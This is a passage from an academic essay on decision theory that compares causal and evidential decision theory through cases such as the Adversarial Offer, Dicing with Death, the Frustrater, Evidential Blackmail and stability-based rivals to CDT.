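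Schwarz finds both answers appealing. A causal decision theorist could defend choosing Homs the way two-boxers defend taking both boxes, by saying that the gas is already in place and that it is bad luck that Dionysos rewards the irrational. Or, as Schwarz suggests without committing himself, the man could treat "Aleppo or Damascus" as a single coarse option, which passes the test when he compares it with Homs, and would then be allowed to choose either city. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends CDT against a related family of cases by allowing for risk aversion, but still describes the right causalist response to pure instability as an open problem.

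## Can a predictor exploit an agent that follows the theory?

The instability described so far has mostly led to regret, but it can also cost an agent money. Newcomb's problem is a poor way to exploit someone who follows CDT, because he expects the opaque box to be empty and would never pay more than $1,000 to play. But a seller who can predict his choice can model an offer on Death in Damascus, so that he pays more for a box than she expects it to be worth.

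### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes such an offer. A seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, so if she predicted that he would buy nothing, both boxes hold $3. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all this.

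Let p0, p1 and p2 be the buyer's credences that she predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1 and a purchase of box 2, so that they add up to 1. Box 1 holds the money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so his credence that it is full is p0 + p2. For box 2 it is p0 + p1. These sum to 1 + p0, which is at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. A 1/2 chance of $3 is worth $1.50. Whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, some box therefore has an expected value, by CDT's calculation, at least $0.50 above its price, and CDT recommends buying.

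But the box he buys is full only if the seller predicted his choice wrongly, which happens 25% of the time. His average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so the seller gains an average of $0.25. EDT uses the 25% figure from the start and recommends buying nothing. The follower of CDT adopts the same figure as soon as he has paid.

Two-boxers can explain why they end up poor in Newcomb's problem by saying that they never had a million to take. The buyer has no such excuse, since he could have kept his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that anyone who can predict a follower of CDT has a reason to make him this offer, whereas nobody gains by putting a two-boxer in front of Newcomb's boxes.

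The seller can profit with any accuracy above 50% if she sets the prize correctly. Suppose she predicts which box he will buy with 55% accuracy and lowers the prize to $2.10. Some box is still worth at least $1.05 according to CDT, but the box he buys is worth 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945, so she makes about five cents a sale. People are often this predictable even when it hurts them. One online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

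### Can the buyer protect himself?

Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't help by itself. The buyer ends up evenly divided between the boxes, still values each at $1.50 or more, and picks one. If the seller can foresee that pick, the buyer loses as before. Ratifiability doesn't help either, because no option is ratifiable. If the buyer is confident of buying one box, he would rather have the other, and if he is confident of buying nothing, he must think that both are probably full and so would rather buy one.

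The buyer could do better by tossing an unpredictable coin. If the seller fills one box and he chooses between them by a fair toss, he makes $0.50 on average. But CDT never ranks tossing a coin above buying the better box. Under CDT, he may toss the coin only to break a tie, and he would follow the theory just as faithfully by breaking ties alphabetically. The seller can also discourage coin tossing by watching the buyer and emptying both boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing it then causes the boxes to be empty, so under CDT he should not toss it, and he must again make a choice she can predict.

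A defender might say that anyone so predictable isn't really following CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can always predict it, so on this view no such program could follow CDT. That is a serious drawback for a theory of rational choice, particularly one that people might want to build into machines.

A more promising defence gives up the assumption that the buyer has a single credence for each box. He might consider several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He then buys nothing, and he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, Rhys Borchert argues that rules of this kind deserve more attention because evidence can be too unspecific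 to fix a precise credence, and he thinks the point carries over to the Adversarial Offer. It may well, but such a rule replaces CDT's formula, so the Adversarial Offer remains an objection to CDT as philosophers usually state it.

### Dicing with Death

In Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), the man in Damascus can pay a merchant a small fee to toss a coin and send him to Aleppo on heads or keep him in Damascus on tails. Death can foresee whether he will pay, but not how the coin will land. Buying the toss therefore raises the man's chance of living from almost nothing to one half.

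CDT still refuses the toss. Let survival be worth 10, death 0, and the fee d. Let q be the man's credence that Death is waiting in Damascus. Aleppo is worth 10q, Damascus is worth 10 × (1 − q), and the toss is worth 5 − d. The values of the two cities average 5, so the better one is always worth at least 5, which is more than the toss is worth.

The usual reply is that a man who deliberates properly stops at equal credences in the two cities. As William Harper put it, he has reasoned himself into becoming a chance device, so he has no need to pay for one. Whether that saves him depends on what Death can foresee. Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death* works through the possibilities, taking indecision as CDT's answer:

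| What Death can foresee | Average result with CDT | Average result with EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin, but not how indecision ends | 5 | 0 |
| How indecision ends, but not the coin | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

So CDT does better than EDT in two of the four versions, and Ahmed's argument depends on the third row. For that row, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision, because indecision would be fatal and so unstable. Tossing the coin isn't stable either, since a man who is confident that he will toss it would rather save the fee, so CDT recommends nothing. Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. Suppose the merchant demanded both of the man's arms. If the man were confident that he would agree, he would think Death equally likely to be in either city, and he would have the same chance of surviving, with his arms intact,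 if he went straight to Aleppo. Even so, Schwarz grants that if one has to rank the unstable options, deciding to toss comes first.

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation that appeared online in 2025, argues that the third row may not be coherent. If Death predicts from past behaviour, he has no relevant behaviour to use, because the man has never faced this choice and would probably have died if he had. If Death simulates the man's reasoning, the simulation reaches the same 50:50 equilibrium and cannot predict his final pick. The argument about simulation fails because, although the pick looks random to the man, a complete simulation would include whatever settles the tie, as it plainly would for a program that settles ties alphabetically.

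Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In the first, a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties reads the kicker's movements, and the kicker has a gadget that randomizes the shot's direction at the last instant but leaves a small scar. Using it is clearly sensible. In the second, the goalkeeper decides which way to dive when the kicker walks onto the pitch, then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget is pointless there, and that Dicing with Death resembles this kick. But if the second goalkeeper stops 99% of the shots that players aim themselves and only half of those the gadget aims, players who accept the scar will score far more often. Someone who doubts CDT will take that as a reason to use the gadget. Lu accepts Ahmed's calculation and agrees that followers of CDT will fare badly if the case is possible and they can't randomize for themselves, but attributes this to unlucky circumstances.

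Dicing with Death therefore counts against CDT only when Death can foresee how the man breaks ties but not how the coin lands. A deterministic machine offered a physically random number could plausibly be in the man's position.

### A ticket that pays on survival

The same condition applies to a bet added to the original Death in Damascus. A ticket costs $1 and pays $11 if the man survives. He chooses a city and whether to buy the ticket in a single decision, so he has four options.

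The man who begins 90% confident that he will go to Aleppo gives himself a 0.892 chance of surviving in Damascus. If he acts on his starting credences, he values the ticket at $9.81 and chooses to stay in Damascus and buy it. Once he notices his decision, he gives himself only a 0.01 chance of surviving, and the ticket is worth 11 cents to him. The seller can then buy it back for 12 cents and keep 88 cents of the dollar he paid.

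Deliberating to equilibrium lowers the man's estimate of the ticket's value but doesn't protect him, because at equal credences he still values it at 0.5 × $11 = $5.50 and buys it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem with Joyce. If Death can foresee the man's pick, the ticket pays 1% of the time and loses him 89 cents on average. If Death can't, the man survives half the time and the ticket is worth buying.

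So the bet exploits both the version of CDT that acts on starting credences and the version that waits for equilibrium, as long as the seller bundles the ticket with the journey. If she offered the ticket separately, either before or after he chose a city, he would treat the journey as something to predict and turn the ticket down.

### The Frustrater

In Spencer and Wells's Frustrater case, the agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that share $100. The envelope guarantees $40, but CDT still rejects it for a box that will probably be empty. Deliberating doesn't change this, because at every stage at least one box looks better than the envelope, and the agent's credence in taking the envelope falls to 0.

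Their everyday counterpart is a commuter who can take either of two highways or a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is far slower, but which highway is faster changes from day to day. Because commuters think alike, everybody else has probably chosen the same highway as she has, so she should take the ferry.

Everyone who faces the Frustrater chooses in a room with $140, so a two-boxer can't blame the environment. In Newcomb's problem they can, because only one-boxers choose in rooms that contain a million dollars. Spencer and Wells make this argument about a variant they call the Semi-Frustrater. The agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and receives the contents of the box of that colour. One box holds $100, and the predictor has tried to make it the colour the agent won't press. The predictor is right 90% of the time about people who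 use their right hand but only 50% of the time about people who use their left. Using the right hand earns an extra $5.

Pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, whichever box holds the $100, so CDT always recommends the right hand. On average, agents who use the right hand get 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, and agents who use the left get $50.

Solomon argues that the Frustrater case reveals ordinary risk aversion, not a new fault in CDT. The argument uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which allows for risk aversion. To value an option, the agent starts with the value of its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square the probability.

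Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 0.25 for each box. Box A then offers a 0.75 chance of at least $50 and a 0.25 chance of $50 more, so its ordinary expected value is 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 50 = $50. If the agent squares these probabilities, the value falls to 0.5625 × 50 + 0.0625 × 50 = $31.25, and the agent prefers the $40 envelope. If this agent also deliberates to equilibrium against a predictor who is right 90% of the time, it ends up about 85% confident that it will take the envelope. A causalist who thinks such caution is irrational can dismiss the envelope's appeal as another example of that irrationality.

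This reply works for the original amounts of money, but not in general. *Newcomb, Frustrated* (Borchert and Spencer 2023) doubles the money in the boxes to $200 and leaves the envelope at $40. The larger prize shouldn't tempt an agent who expects to find an empty box. But for the agent who squares probabilities, one of the boxes is now always worth at least $50, so it never takes the envelope. A more cautious agent would also give up the envelope if the prize were large enough. Risk aversion doesn't help at all in the Semi-Frustrater, where the right hand pays more in every state. Solomon points out that it doesn't help in Dicing with Death either, because at equilibrium the coin and the two cities have the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities.

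### Paying to avoid one's own choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their offer to make the loss certain. The seller predicts the buyer's choice on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if he pays her $0.20. He would lose nothing if he refused and then bought no box. But he can't bind himself on Monday to a choice on Tuesday, and he knows that on Tuesday he will follow CDT and buy a box, so he pays.

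On Monday, a buyer who follows CDT forecasts Tuesday's purchase as he would any other event. He agrees with the seller that the box he buys will be full only 25% of the time, so he expects to lose $0.25 and pays $0.20 to avoid that loss. A follower of EDT who knew that he would switch to CDT overnight would also pay, because the loss comes from what he will do under CDT on Tuesday. If the buyer instead followed the plan he would have chosen on Monday, he would refuse to pay the $0.20, but this doesn't help in the original offer, which has only one decision.

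Spencer (2021), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, describes a case called Two Rooms, which Solomon also calls Two Doors. An agent can enter Room 1 and get $35, or enter Room 2 and face the Frustrater. Room 2 contains an envelope that she knows she can take to get $40. But if she knows that she follows CDT, she knows that she will take a box instead. Suppose she has a credence of 0.4 that box A holds the $100, 0.4 that box B does, and 0.2 that each holds $50. Suppose also that when one box has all the money, she expects to choose it 20% of the time. Room 2 is then worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = $26 to her, so she enters Room 1 for the $35.

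Spencer argues that this breaks what he calls the Guaranteed Principle, under which a rational agent prefers a decision in which some option is sure to pay a given sum to one in which every option pays less. Someone who expects to choose badly might sensibly avoid the better decision, but a perfectly rational agent never needs to guard against her own choices.

Solomon answers that a risk-averse causalist would take the envelope, so she can expect $40 and enter Room 2. But expecting to take the envelope makes the boxes look safer. If she is sure of taking it and the predictor is right 90% of the time, she is 90% confident that both boxes hold $50. If she squares probabilities to reflect her risk aversion, and the predictor's errors are split evenly between the boxes, each box is worth about $45 to her, so she would rather take a box. At Solomon's equilibrium she is only 85% sure of taking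 the envelope, which leaves a 13% chance of getting nothing. By the same weighting, Room 2 is then worth about $30, so she still takes the $35. An even more cautious agent could be content with the envelope, but the more reliable the predictor, the more caution she needs.

Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* uses the same difference between present and future choices. The agent can take box A now, take box B now, or take $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. A brain scan has already forecast which box she will end up taking, and the other box holds a million dollars. An agent who follows CDT values at least one of the boxes at $500,000 or more if she takes it now, but she expects to miss the million if she chooses later, so she turns down a free $1,000.

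### Does a guaranteed loss show that an agent is irrational?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Many philosophers, including Spencer, doubt that accepting one over a series of decisions proves anything. His example is a case he calls Ahmed's Insurance. A transparent box contains $10. An opaque box contains $50 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take it alone, or a debt of $50 if he expected her to take both. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on whether he was right. If she bets that he was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that he was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

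| Choice and bet | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only, bet he was right | $75 | −$125 |
| Opaque box only, bet he was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet he was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet he was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

Whatever she does first, she will think that the predictor was probably right and bet accordingly. If she initially thinks the $50 and the debt equally likely, taking only the opaque box has a causal value of 0.5 × 75 − 0.5 × 125 = −$25, while taking both has a value of −$15. So she takes both and is certain to lose $15, although a different pair of choices would certainly have won her $25. Spencer finds neither choice irrational. Her earlier and later selves are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each does what it judges best.

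Other theories have similar problems. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, EDT recommends paying in advance to be bound to take only one box, but recommends taking both once the agent has seen the money. Rothfus argues in *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice* that, under the assumptions behind these objections, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is inconsistent over time.

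Neither excuse fits the two-stage cases well. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's scan separates the two points of view, since a commitment made before it affects the money and a choice made afterwards doesn't. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that no such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. Two Rooms isn't a prisoner's dilemma either. If the agent thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $100, her earlier and later selves agree that every plan that starts with Room 2 has a causal value of at least $40, yet she still walks into Room 1 for $35. A causalist who rejects every argument that relies on a series of decisions still has to explain the original Adversarial Offer, in which the buyer makes one choice, could have declined, and loses 25 cents on average.

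## Can evidential reasoning or a revised causal theory give stable advice?

EDT recommends turning down the Adversarial Offer. Its advice doesn't change while the agent deliberates, because the conditional probabilities it uses don't depend on how confident the agent is of performing an act. Given that he goes to Aleppo, the man in Damascus has a 0.01 chance of surviving, whether he thinks he will probably go or probably stay. EDT compares the chance of survival he would assign to Aleppo if he were sure of going there with the chance he would assign to Damascus if he were sure of staying.

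In the original story the cities tie at 0.01, so EDT permits either. If the ride is unpleasant, Aleppo is worth −0.09 and the merchant should stay in Damascus. Paul should not press the button and Mary should not shoot, because each act has a negative value for someone who is sure of doing it. EDT also recommends the merchant's coin toss in Dicing with Death and the $40 envelope in the Frustrater. CDT's critics wanted these answers, and EDT gives them without any extra rule about equilibria. Its drawback is that it sometimes recommends paying for good news.

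### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI agent that trades on the stock market and hears a rumour about the head of a company it has invested in. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the agent's source code, can predict its choices perfectly, and finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher writes to the agent to ask for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. In the message, the researcher explains this procedure but doesn't reveal whether there is a scandal.

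Once the agent has the message, paying would mean there is no scandal, so the agent would lose only the $100 million. Refusing would mean there is a scandal, so the agent would lose $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because the payment has no effect on whether the scandal happened.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays when asked | Gets the message, loses $100 million | Gets no message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
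| Agent that refuses | Gets no message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

One-boxers often point out that they end up richer than two-boxers, but here the same kind of comparison counts against EDT. A follower of EDT can correctly reply that, among agents that receive the message, those that pay lose less. But this is only because the researcher messages agents that would refuse only when there is a scandal.

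### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that EDT, properly applied, doesn't recommend acting for the sake of good news. In the earlier example, a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Eells held that such a gene can affect whether a person smokes only by affecting what she believes and wants. Suppose that 80% of people with a strong craving have the gene. A woman who notices her craving should already be 80% confident that she has it. If the gene makes no further difference to what people with that craving do, 80% of both the smokers and the abstainers among them have it. She learns nothing about her genes by smoking, so EDT gives her no reason to abstain.

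Let C be the common cause, A the act, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells's premise is that P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C). If the agent knows T, then P(C | A) = P(C | not A), so the act is no evidence about the cause.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains that the tickle defence is named after an imaginary agent whose little finger tickles exactly when the million is in Newcomb's opaque box. Once the agent has checked for the tickle, his choice gives him no further evidence about the box. Eells thought that knowing one's own beliefs and desires would have the same effect, and called this knowledge a "metatickle". His condition, quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), is that the agent "monitors" the relevant aspects of its deliberation. An agent that does this takes both boxes even under EDT.

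Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, gives three reasons this won't always work. People may not know their own beliefs and desires. They may know them but not exactly how they will lead to a choice, so the choice can still be news. And EDT is also supposed to evaluate the acts of people who don't reflect at all, who may never notice a tickle. Soares and Fallenstein add Evidential Blackmail as another case the defence doesn't cover. The researcher in their case predicts the final decision, so an agent that knows its inclinations but hasn't yet decided must still treat paying as proof that there is no scandal.

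Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation gave the defence little support, because a follower of EDT who starts out undecided in Newcomb's problem ends up most probably taking one box. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) changes one of the model's assumptions. As Khan describes the new version, the agent's credences shift towards the act with the higher evidential value. At the same time, the agent learns about the beliefs and desires behind its choice, which brings the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing closer together. With the usual payoffs, two-boxing has the higher evidential value once the gap between these probabilities is below $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001. If the gap closes, the agent ends up taking both boxes, however fast each process runs.

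The model assumes that the gap closes. Huttegger allows that this assumption can fail, for instance when the agent believes that the predictor knows more than he does about how he decides. But Huttegger treats agents whose beliefs, desires and decision rule fully determine their acts as the natural subject of decision theory. His concession is a large one, since the predictor in Newcomb's problem may well know more about the agent than the agent does.

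Khan applies the model to Death in Damascus, with survival worth 10, death worth 0, and flight to Aleppo reducing utility by 1. These are the utilities from the version with the unpleasant ride, multiplied by ten, so a causalist who deliberates to equilibrium ends with a credence of about 0.45 in fleeing. (Khan gives 0.474, but a 99% accurate appointment book yields about 0.45.) Reconciling the two theories would require the follower of EDT to end with the same credence.

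Let s be the probability that the book names Aleppo if the man stays, and f the probability that it names Aleppo if he flees. Staying is worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10f, so staying is better whenever s + f is above 0.9. At the start, s is 0.01 and f is 0.99, so their sum is 1. On the route Khan considers most plausible, s and f approach each other at the same rate, so their sum remains 1. They meet at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing is worth 4, and the man becomes certain that he will stay.

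So the two theories still disagree. Khan proves that in every two-option problem with this structure, the model reconciles EDT with CDT only if the agent starts in exactly the right place or takes a less direct route at exactly the right speed. Newcomb's problem is easier because its result depends on the gap between the two probabilities, and every route to independence closes that gap.

The man's final beliefs are also odd. He is sure he will stay in Damascus, and the book is right 99% of the time, yet he gives himself an even chance of living. If he has learned what kind of person he is, he ought to be able to infer which city the book names.

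### What a real predictor could do

The tickle defence depends on what the predictor knows and the agent doesn't, which the usual description of Newcomb's problem leaves vague. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) tries to settle the problem by specifying how the predictor works. On Neal's account, a case counts as Newcomb's problem only if, given the act, nothing the agent knows while deliberating changes the probability that the prediction is right.

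Some well-known stories fail this test. In one by Viger, Hefer and Viger, an oracle on a game show asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. EDT then agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes.

Neal argues that a predictor could meet the condition with today's methods, by sorting people into categories and using records of what people in each category tend to choose. Participants would have to know how accurate the predictions are without knowing how people like them usually choose. The predictions would be far from perfect, but accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Neal thinks that anyone who pictures this set-up in detail will see that taking both boxes is rational.

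Neal argues, however, that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell that it wasn't the real participant. A simulated participant who takes one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real participant's box. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it is real or simulated, and cares only about the real participant's winnings. The causal value of one-boxing then exceeds that of two-boxing by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends one-boxing too. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, choosing at random may be better still.

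Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version. The simulation argument is the stronger half of the case, because it explains one-boxing by what the choice causes. If the predictor uses categories, an evidentialist can accept every detail of the set-up and still prefer the option correlated with more money. Neal also finds that CDT can become unstable in "Newcomb insurance", a variant with two decisions in sequence, if the predictor uses simulation, though reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible choice.

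### Comparing shortfalls

Several philosophers have tried to combine the stability of EDT with CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem. They start from the shortfalls that Armendt's "just pick" ignores. An option's shortfall is how much worse the agent expects it to be than the alternative, once the agent is confident of choosing it. In David James Barnett's theory of graded ratifiability, the agent should prefer the one of two options with the smaller shortfall.

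Gallow applies this idea to a version of Death in Damascus in which Death tends to guess Damascus. Death correctly predicts 90% of the people who go to Damascus but only 60% of those who go to Aleppo, and survival is worth 10. If the man is confident of going to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 4 and Damascus is worth 6, a shortfall of 2. If he is confident of going to Damascus, Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo is worth 9, a shortfall of 8. He should go to Aleppo because its shortfall is smaller. The calculation doesn't depend on how likely he thinks he is to go to either city, so the advice is stable.

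If each option looks better than the other once chosen, the agent should prefer the one with the larger advantage. Suppose a fairy godmother, who predicts as accurately as Death, has left a cake worth 10 in the city she predicted the man would choose. Damascus then has an advantage of 8 and Aleppo an advantage of 2, so the man should go to Damascus.

Comparing shortfalls often gives the same advice as EDT, but not always:

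| Problem | EDT | Comparing shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes (always $1,000 better) |
| Damascus with the unpleasant ride | Damascus (0.01 against −0.09) | Damascus (shortfall 0.88 against 1.08) |
| Psychopath Button | Refrain (0 against −89) | Refrain (shortfall 10 against 89) |
| Murder Lesion, with the credences used earlier | Refrain (0 against −6) | Shoot (shortfall 6 against 8) |

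The last row is awkward for these theories, which were motivated in large part by Egan's cases. If Mary had a lower chance of hitting Alfred, her shortfalls would favour refraining, but Egan's verdict doesn't seem to depend on the exact chance.

*Tournament Decision Theory* (Podgorski 2022) describes another case where the two approaches disagree. A predictor put $10,000 in box A if it expected the agent to choose A. If it expected the agent to choose box B, it put $1,000 in B and paid $1 million into the agent's bank account. EDT recommends B, because choosing it is evidence of the million. Comparing advantages favours A, which is $10,000 better than B if the agent chooses A, whereas B is only $1,000 better than A if the agent chooses B. The causalist part of the theory is that it leaves out the bank balance, which the agent keeps either way.

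### Three or more options

Barnett's rule can produce circular preferences when there are more than two options. In a case from Gallow, a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts money in one of three boxes, P, Q and R. They put $50 in R if they expect the agent to choose P, $150 in P if they expect Q, and $100 in Q if they expect R. Comparing the boxes two at a time, the agent should prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, so whichever box it picks, there is another it should prefer.

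Wedgwood's rule in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* avoids such cycles. The agent compares each option with a benchmark, such as the average value all the options would have if the agent were confident of choosing that one. It then chooses the option that does best relative to its benchmark. With two options and an average benchmark, this rule gives the same answer as Barnett's.

In Podgorski's example, the man's friends live in Aleppo and Death is practically infallible. Living is worth 1,100 in Aleppo and 1,000 in Damascus, while dying is worth 100 in Aleppo and 0 in Damascus. If he is confident of choosing Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 100 and the two cities average 550, so Aleppo falls short of the average by 450. If he is confident of choosing Damascus, Damascus is worth 0 and the average is again 550, so Damascus falls short by 550. He should choose Aleppo because its shortfall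 is smaller.

Suppose there is a third option, Babylon, which is worth 100 if Death predicted Aleppo and −500 otherwise. Babylon is always worse than Damascus and never better than Aleppo, so adding it should make no difference. But it lowers the average to 400 for Aleppo and 200 for Damascus. The shortfalls become 300 and 200, so the rule now recommends Damascus.

With other payoffs, the rule even recommends the hopeless option. Suppose Babylon is worth −1 whatever Death predicted, and every city is worth −1 if he predicted Babylon. Babylon then matches its benchmark, while Aleppo and Damascus fall far short of theirs. To avoid this, Wedgwood excludes options that don't deserve serious consideration before calculating any benchmark. Podgorski objects that EDT could recommend two-boxing in the same way, by excluding one-boxing in advance. R. A. Briggs also showed that the bad option is no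 longer excluded if it is made very slightly better in one state, because it is then no longer dominated.

Podgorski's own theory treats a decision as a tournament. It compares options in pairs, and the option with the smaller shortfall wins each match. In the version Podgorski uses for illustration, the agent may choose any option in the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. In Dicing with Death, suppose survival is worth 1,000 and the coin toss costs 1. The toss has a shortfall of 1 against either city, and each city has a shortfall of 499 against the toss. The toss wins both its matches, so it is the only permitted choice. Babylon loses all its matches in the cases above, so it can't affect the result.

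Adding a less hopeless option can still change which of the others the agent may choose. If only boxes P and R are available, P has a shortfall of $25 and R one of $10, so the agent must choose R. If Q is available too, each box beats one of the others and loses to the other, and the agent may choose any of the three. Many people think that adding an option shouldn't change how the existing ones compare. Podgorski proves that a theory using these values can meet this condition only if it compares two options solely by what each is worth when chosen, as EDT does. A causalist who wants stability therefore has to accept that adding an option sometimes changes how the others compare.

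Gallow's theory breaks the cycle by ranking the agent's reasons. The strength of each reason is the difference between the two shortfalls, counting an advantage as a negative shortfall. The reason to prefer P to Q has a strength of 115, the reason to prefer Q to R 80, and the reason to prefer R to P only 15. The agent accepts the strongest reasons first and drops any that would complete a cycle, so it ranks P first, Q second and R third. Gallow took the procedure from a voting method by Nicolaus Tideman. Adding an option has a larger effect here than in a tournament. With only P and R available, the agent must choose R, but once Q is available it must choose P.

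The theory can also rank an unratifiable option above a ratifiable one. That seems sensible in Schwarz's Dionysos case, where Homs is the only ratifiable city and choosing it means torture. If Dionysos never errs, Homs is 5 better than Aleppo for a man who has settled on Homs, but Aleppo is 9 better than Homs for a man who has settled on Aleppo. Damascus compares with Homs in the same way, so Gallow's theory lets him avoid the torture.

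Many causalists will find it harder to accept that the theory can recommend a dominated option. In the Semi-Frustrater it recommends using the left hand, even though pressing the same button with the right hand would pay $5 more in every state. Gallow accepts this, and argues that a dominating option can have a similar defect, since an agent who presses a button with the right hand will be fairly sure that the other button would have paid far more. But anyone who accepts this reply can no longer defend two-boxing just by saying that one-boxing is dominated.

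### The conflict with the Sure Thing Principle

Another result shows that any plausible stable theory must give up a principle that orthodox CDT satisfies. Gallow calls a theory stable if it can rank all the options using only the value of each option in each state and the probability of each state conditional on each option. EDT and the theories of Wedgwood, Podgorski and Gallow are all stable in this sense. So is Arntzenius's, because the agent can find the best equilibrium from the same information.

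The Sure Thing Principle comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Gallow uses a causal version. If the agent's choice has no effect on whether E is true, and two options are equally rational supposing that E is false, then one option is at least as rational as the other overall exactly when it is at least as rational supposing that E is true. For example, when somebody offers a bet that the world will end tonight, no money will change hands if it does, so the other party can decide whether to accept by considering only what happens if the world survives.

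Gallow's proof makes two further assumptions. The first is that an option is irrational if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of every other option. The second is that if an agent is neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking, a stable theory should treat a 50% chance of $100 like a sure $50. This second assumption means that the theory's advice to such an agent can depend only on each option's expected payoff, given either that the agent chooses that option or that it chooses a different one.

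Two games bring out the contradiction. In both, the agent takes box A or box B.

- In the Loaded game, there is a 10% chance, whichever box the agent takes, that $1 is in A and B is empty. Otherwise, a perfect predictor has put the $1 in the box the agent doesn't take.
- In the Split game, if the agent takes A, there is a 20% chance that each box holds 50 cents. If it takes B, there is no such chance. Otherwise, a perfect predictor has put $1 in the box the agent doesn't take.

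The agent's choice is evidence about the contents but doesn't affect them. The expected contents are the same in both games:

| | Expected contents of A | Expected contents of B |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent takes A | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| If the agent takes B | $1.00 | $0 |

A stable theory must therefore give the same advice in both games. In the Loaded game, A is plainly better if the 10% possibility occurs. Otherwise the boxes are symmetrical, so a stable theory must rank them equally. By the Sure Thing Principle, A is better overall. In the Split game, both boxes pay the same if each holds 50 cents, so the agent can ignore that possibility. The rest is the same symmetrical game, so the principle makes A and B equally rational, which contradicts the requirement that both games get the same advice.

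Orthodox CDT satisfies the principle because it ranks the boxes equally in the symmetrical game only when the agent considers itself equally likely to take either. Setting aside the 50-cent possibility also lowers the agent's credence that it will take A, since that possibility was evidence of taking A. CDT's advice therefore depends on what the agent expects to do, and this dependence also makes the theory unstable.

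Gallow proves that stability conflicts even with a weaker version of the principle, limited to cases where the two options would have exactly the same outcome if E is false. The proof assumes that an agent may also ignore an option that is certain to turn out worse than every other. The Split game needs only the weaker principle, but the Loaded game needs the full one.

Gallow uses a case called Three Doors to show why people who want stability should accept that addition. Door X costs the agent $100 and door P pays $100, whatever a perfect predictor forecast. Door Q pays $101 if the predictor expected the agent to choose X, and nothing otherwise. Under CDT, an agent who is more than about 99% sure it will choose X must choose Q. Yet X is sure to be the worst choice, and if the agent doesn't choose X, Q pays nothing. It seems the agent should rule out X and then choose P. Orthodox CDT doesn't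 permit that reasoning, and avoiding advice like choosing Q here is one of the main reasons to want a stable theory.

If these assumptions are right, a defender of stability has to accept that a state can matter even when the options pay the same in it. This has some appeal in the Split game. If the agent takes A, there is a 20% chance that B would have done no better, which reduces A's expected shortfall from $1 to 80 cents. But it also means that someone offered a bet can't always ignore the possibility that it will be void, because if accepting the bet is evidence that it will be void, that can change whether accepting is rational.

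## What happens when the agent can rewrite its own decision procedure?

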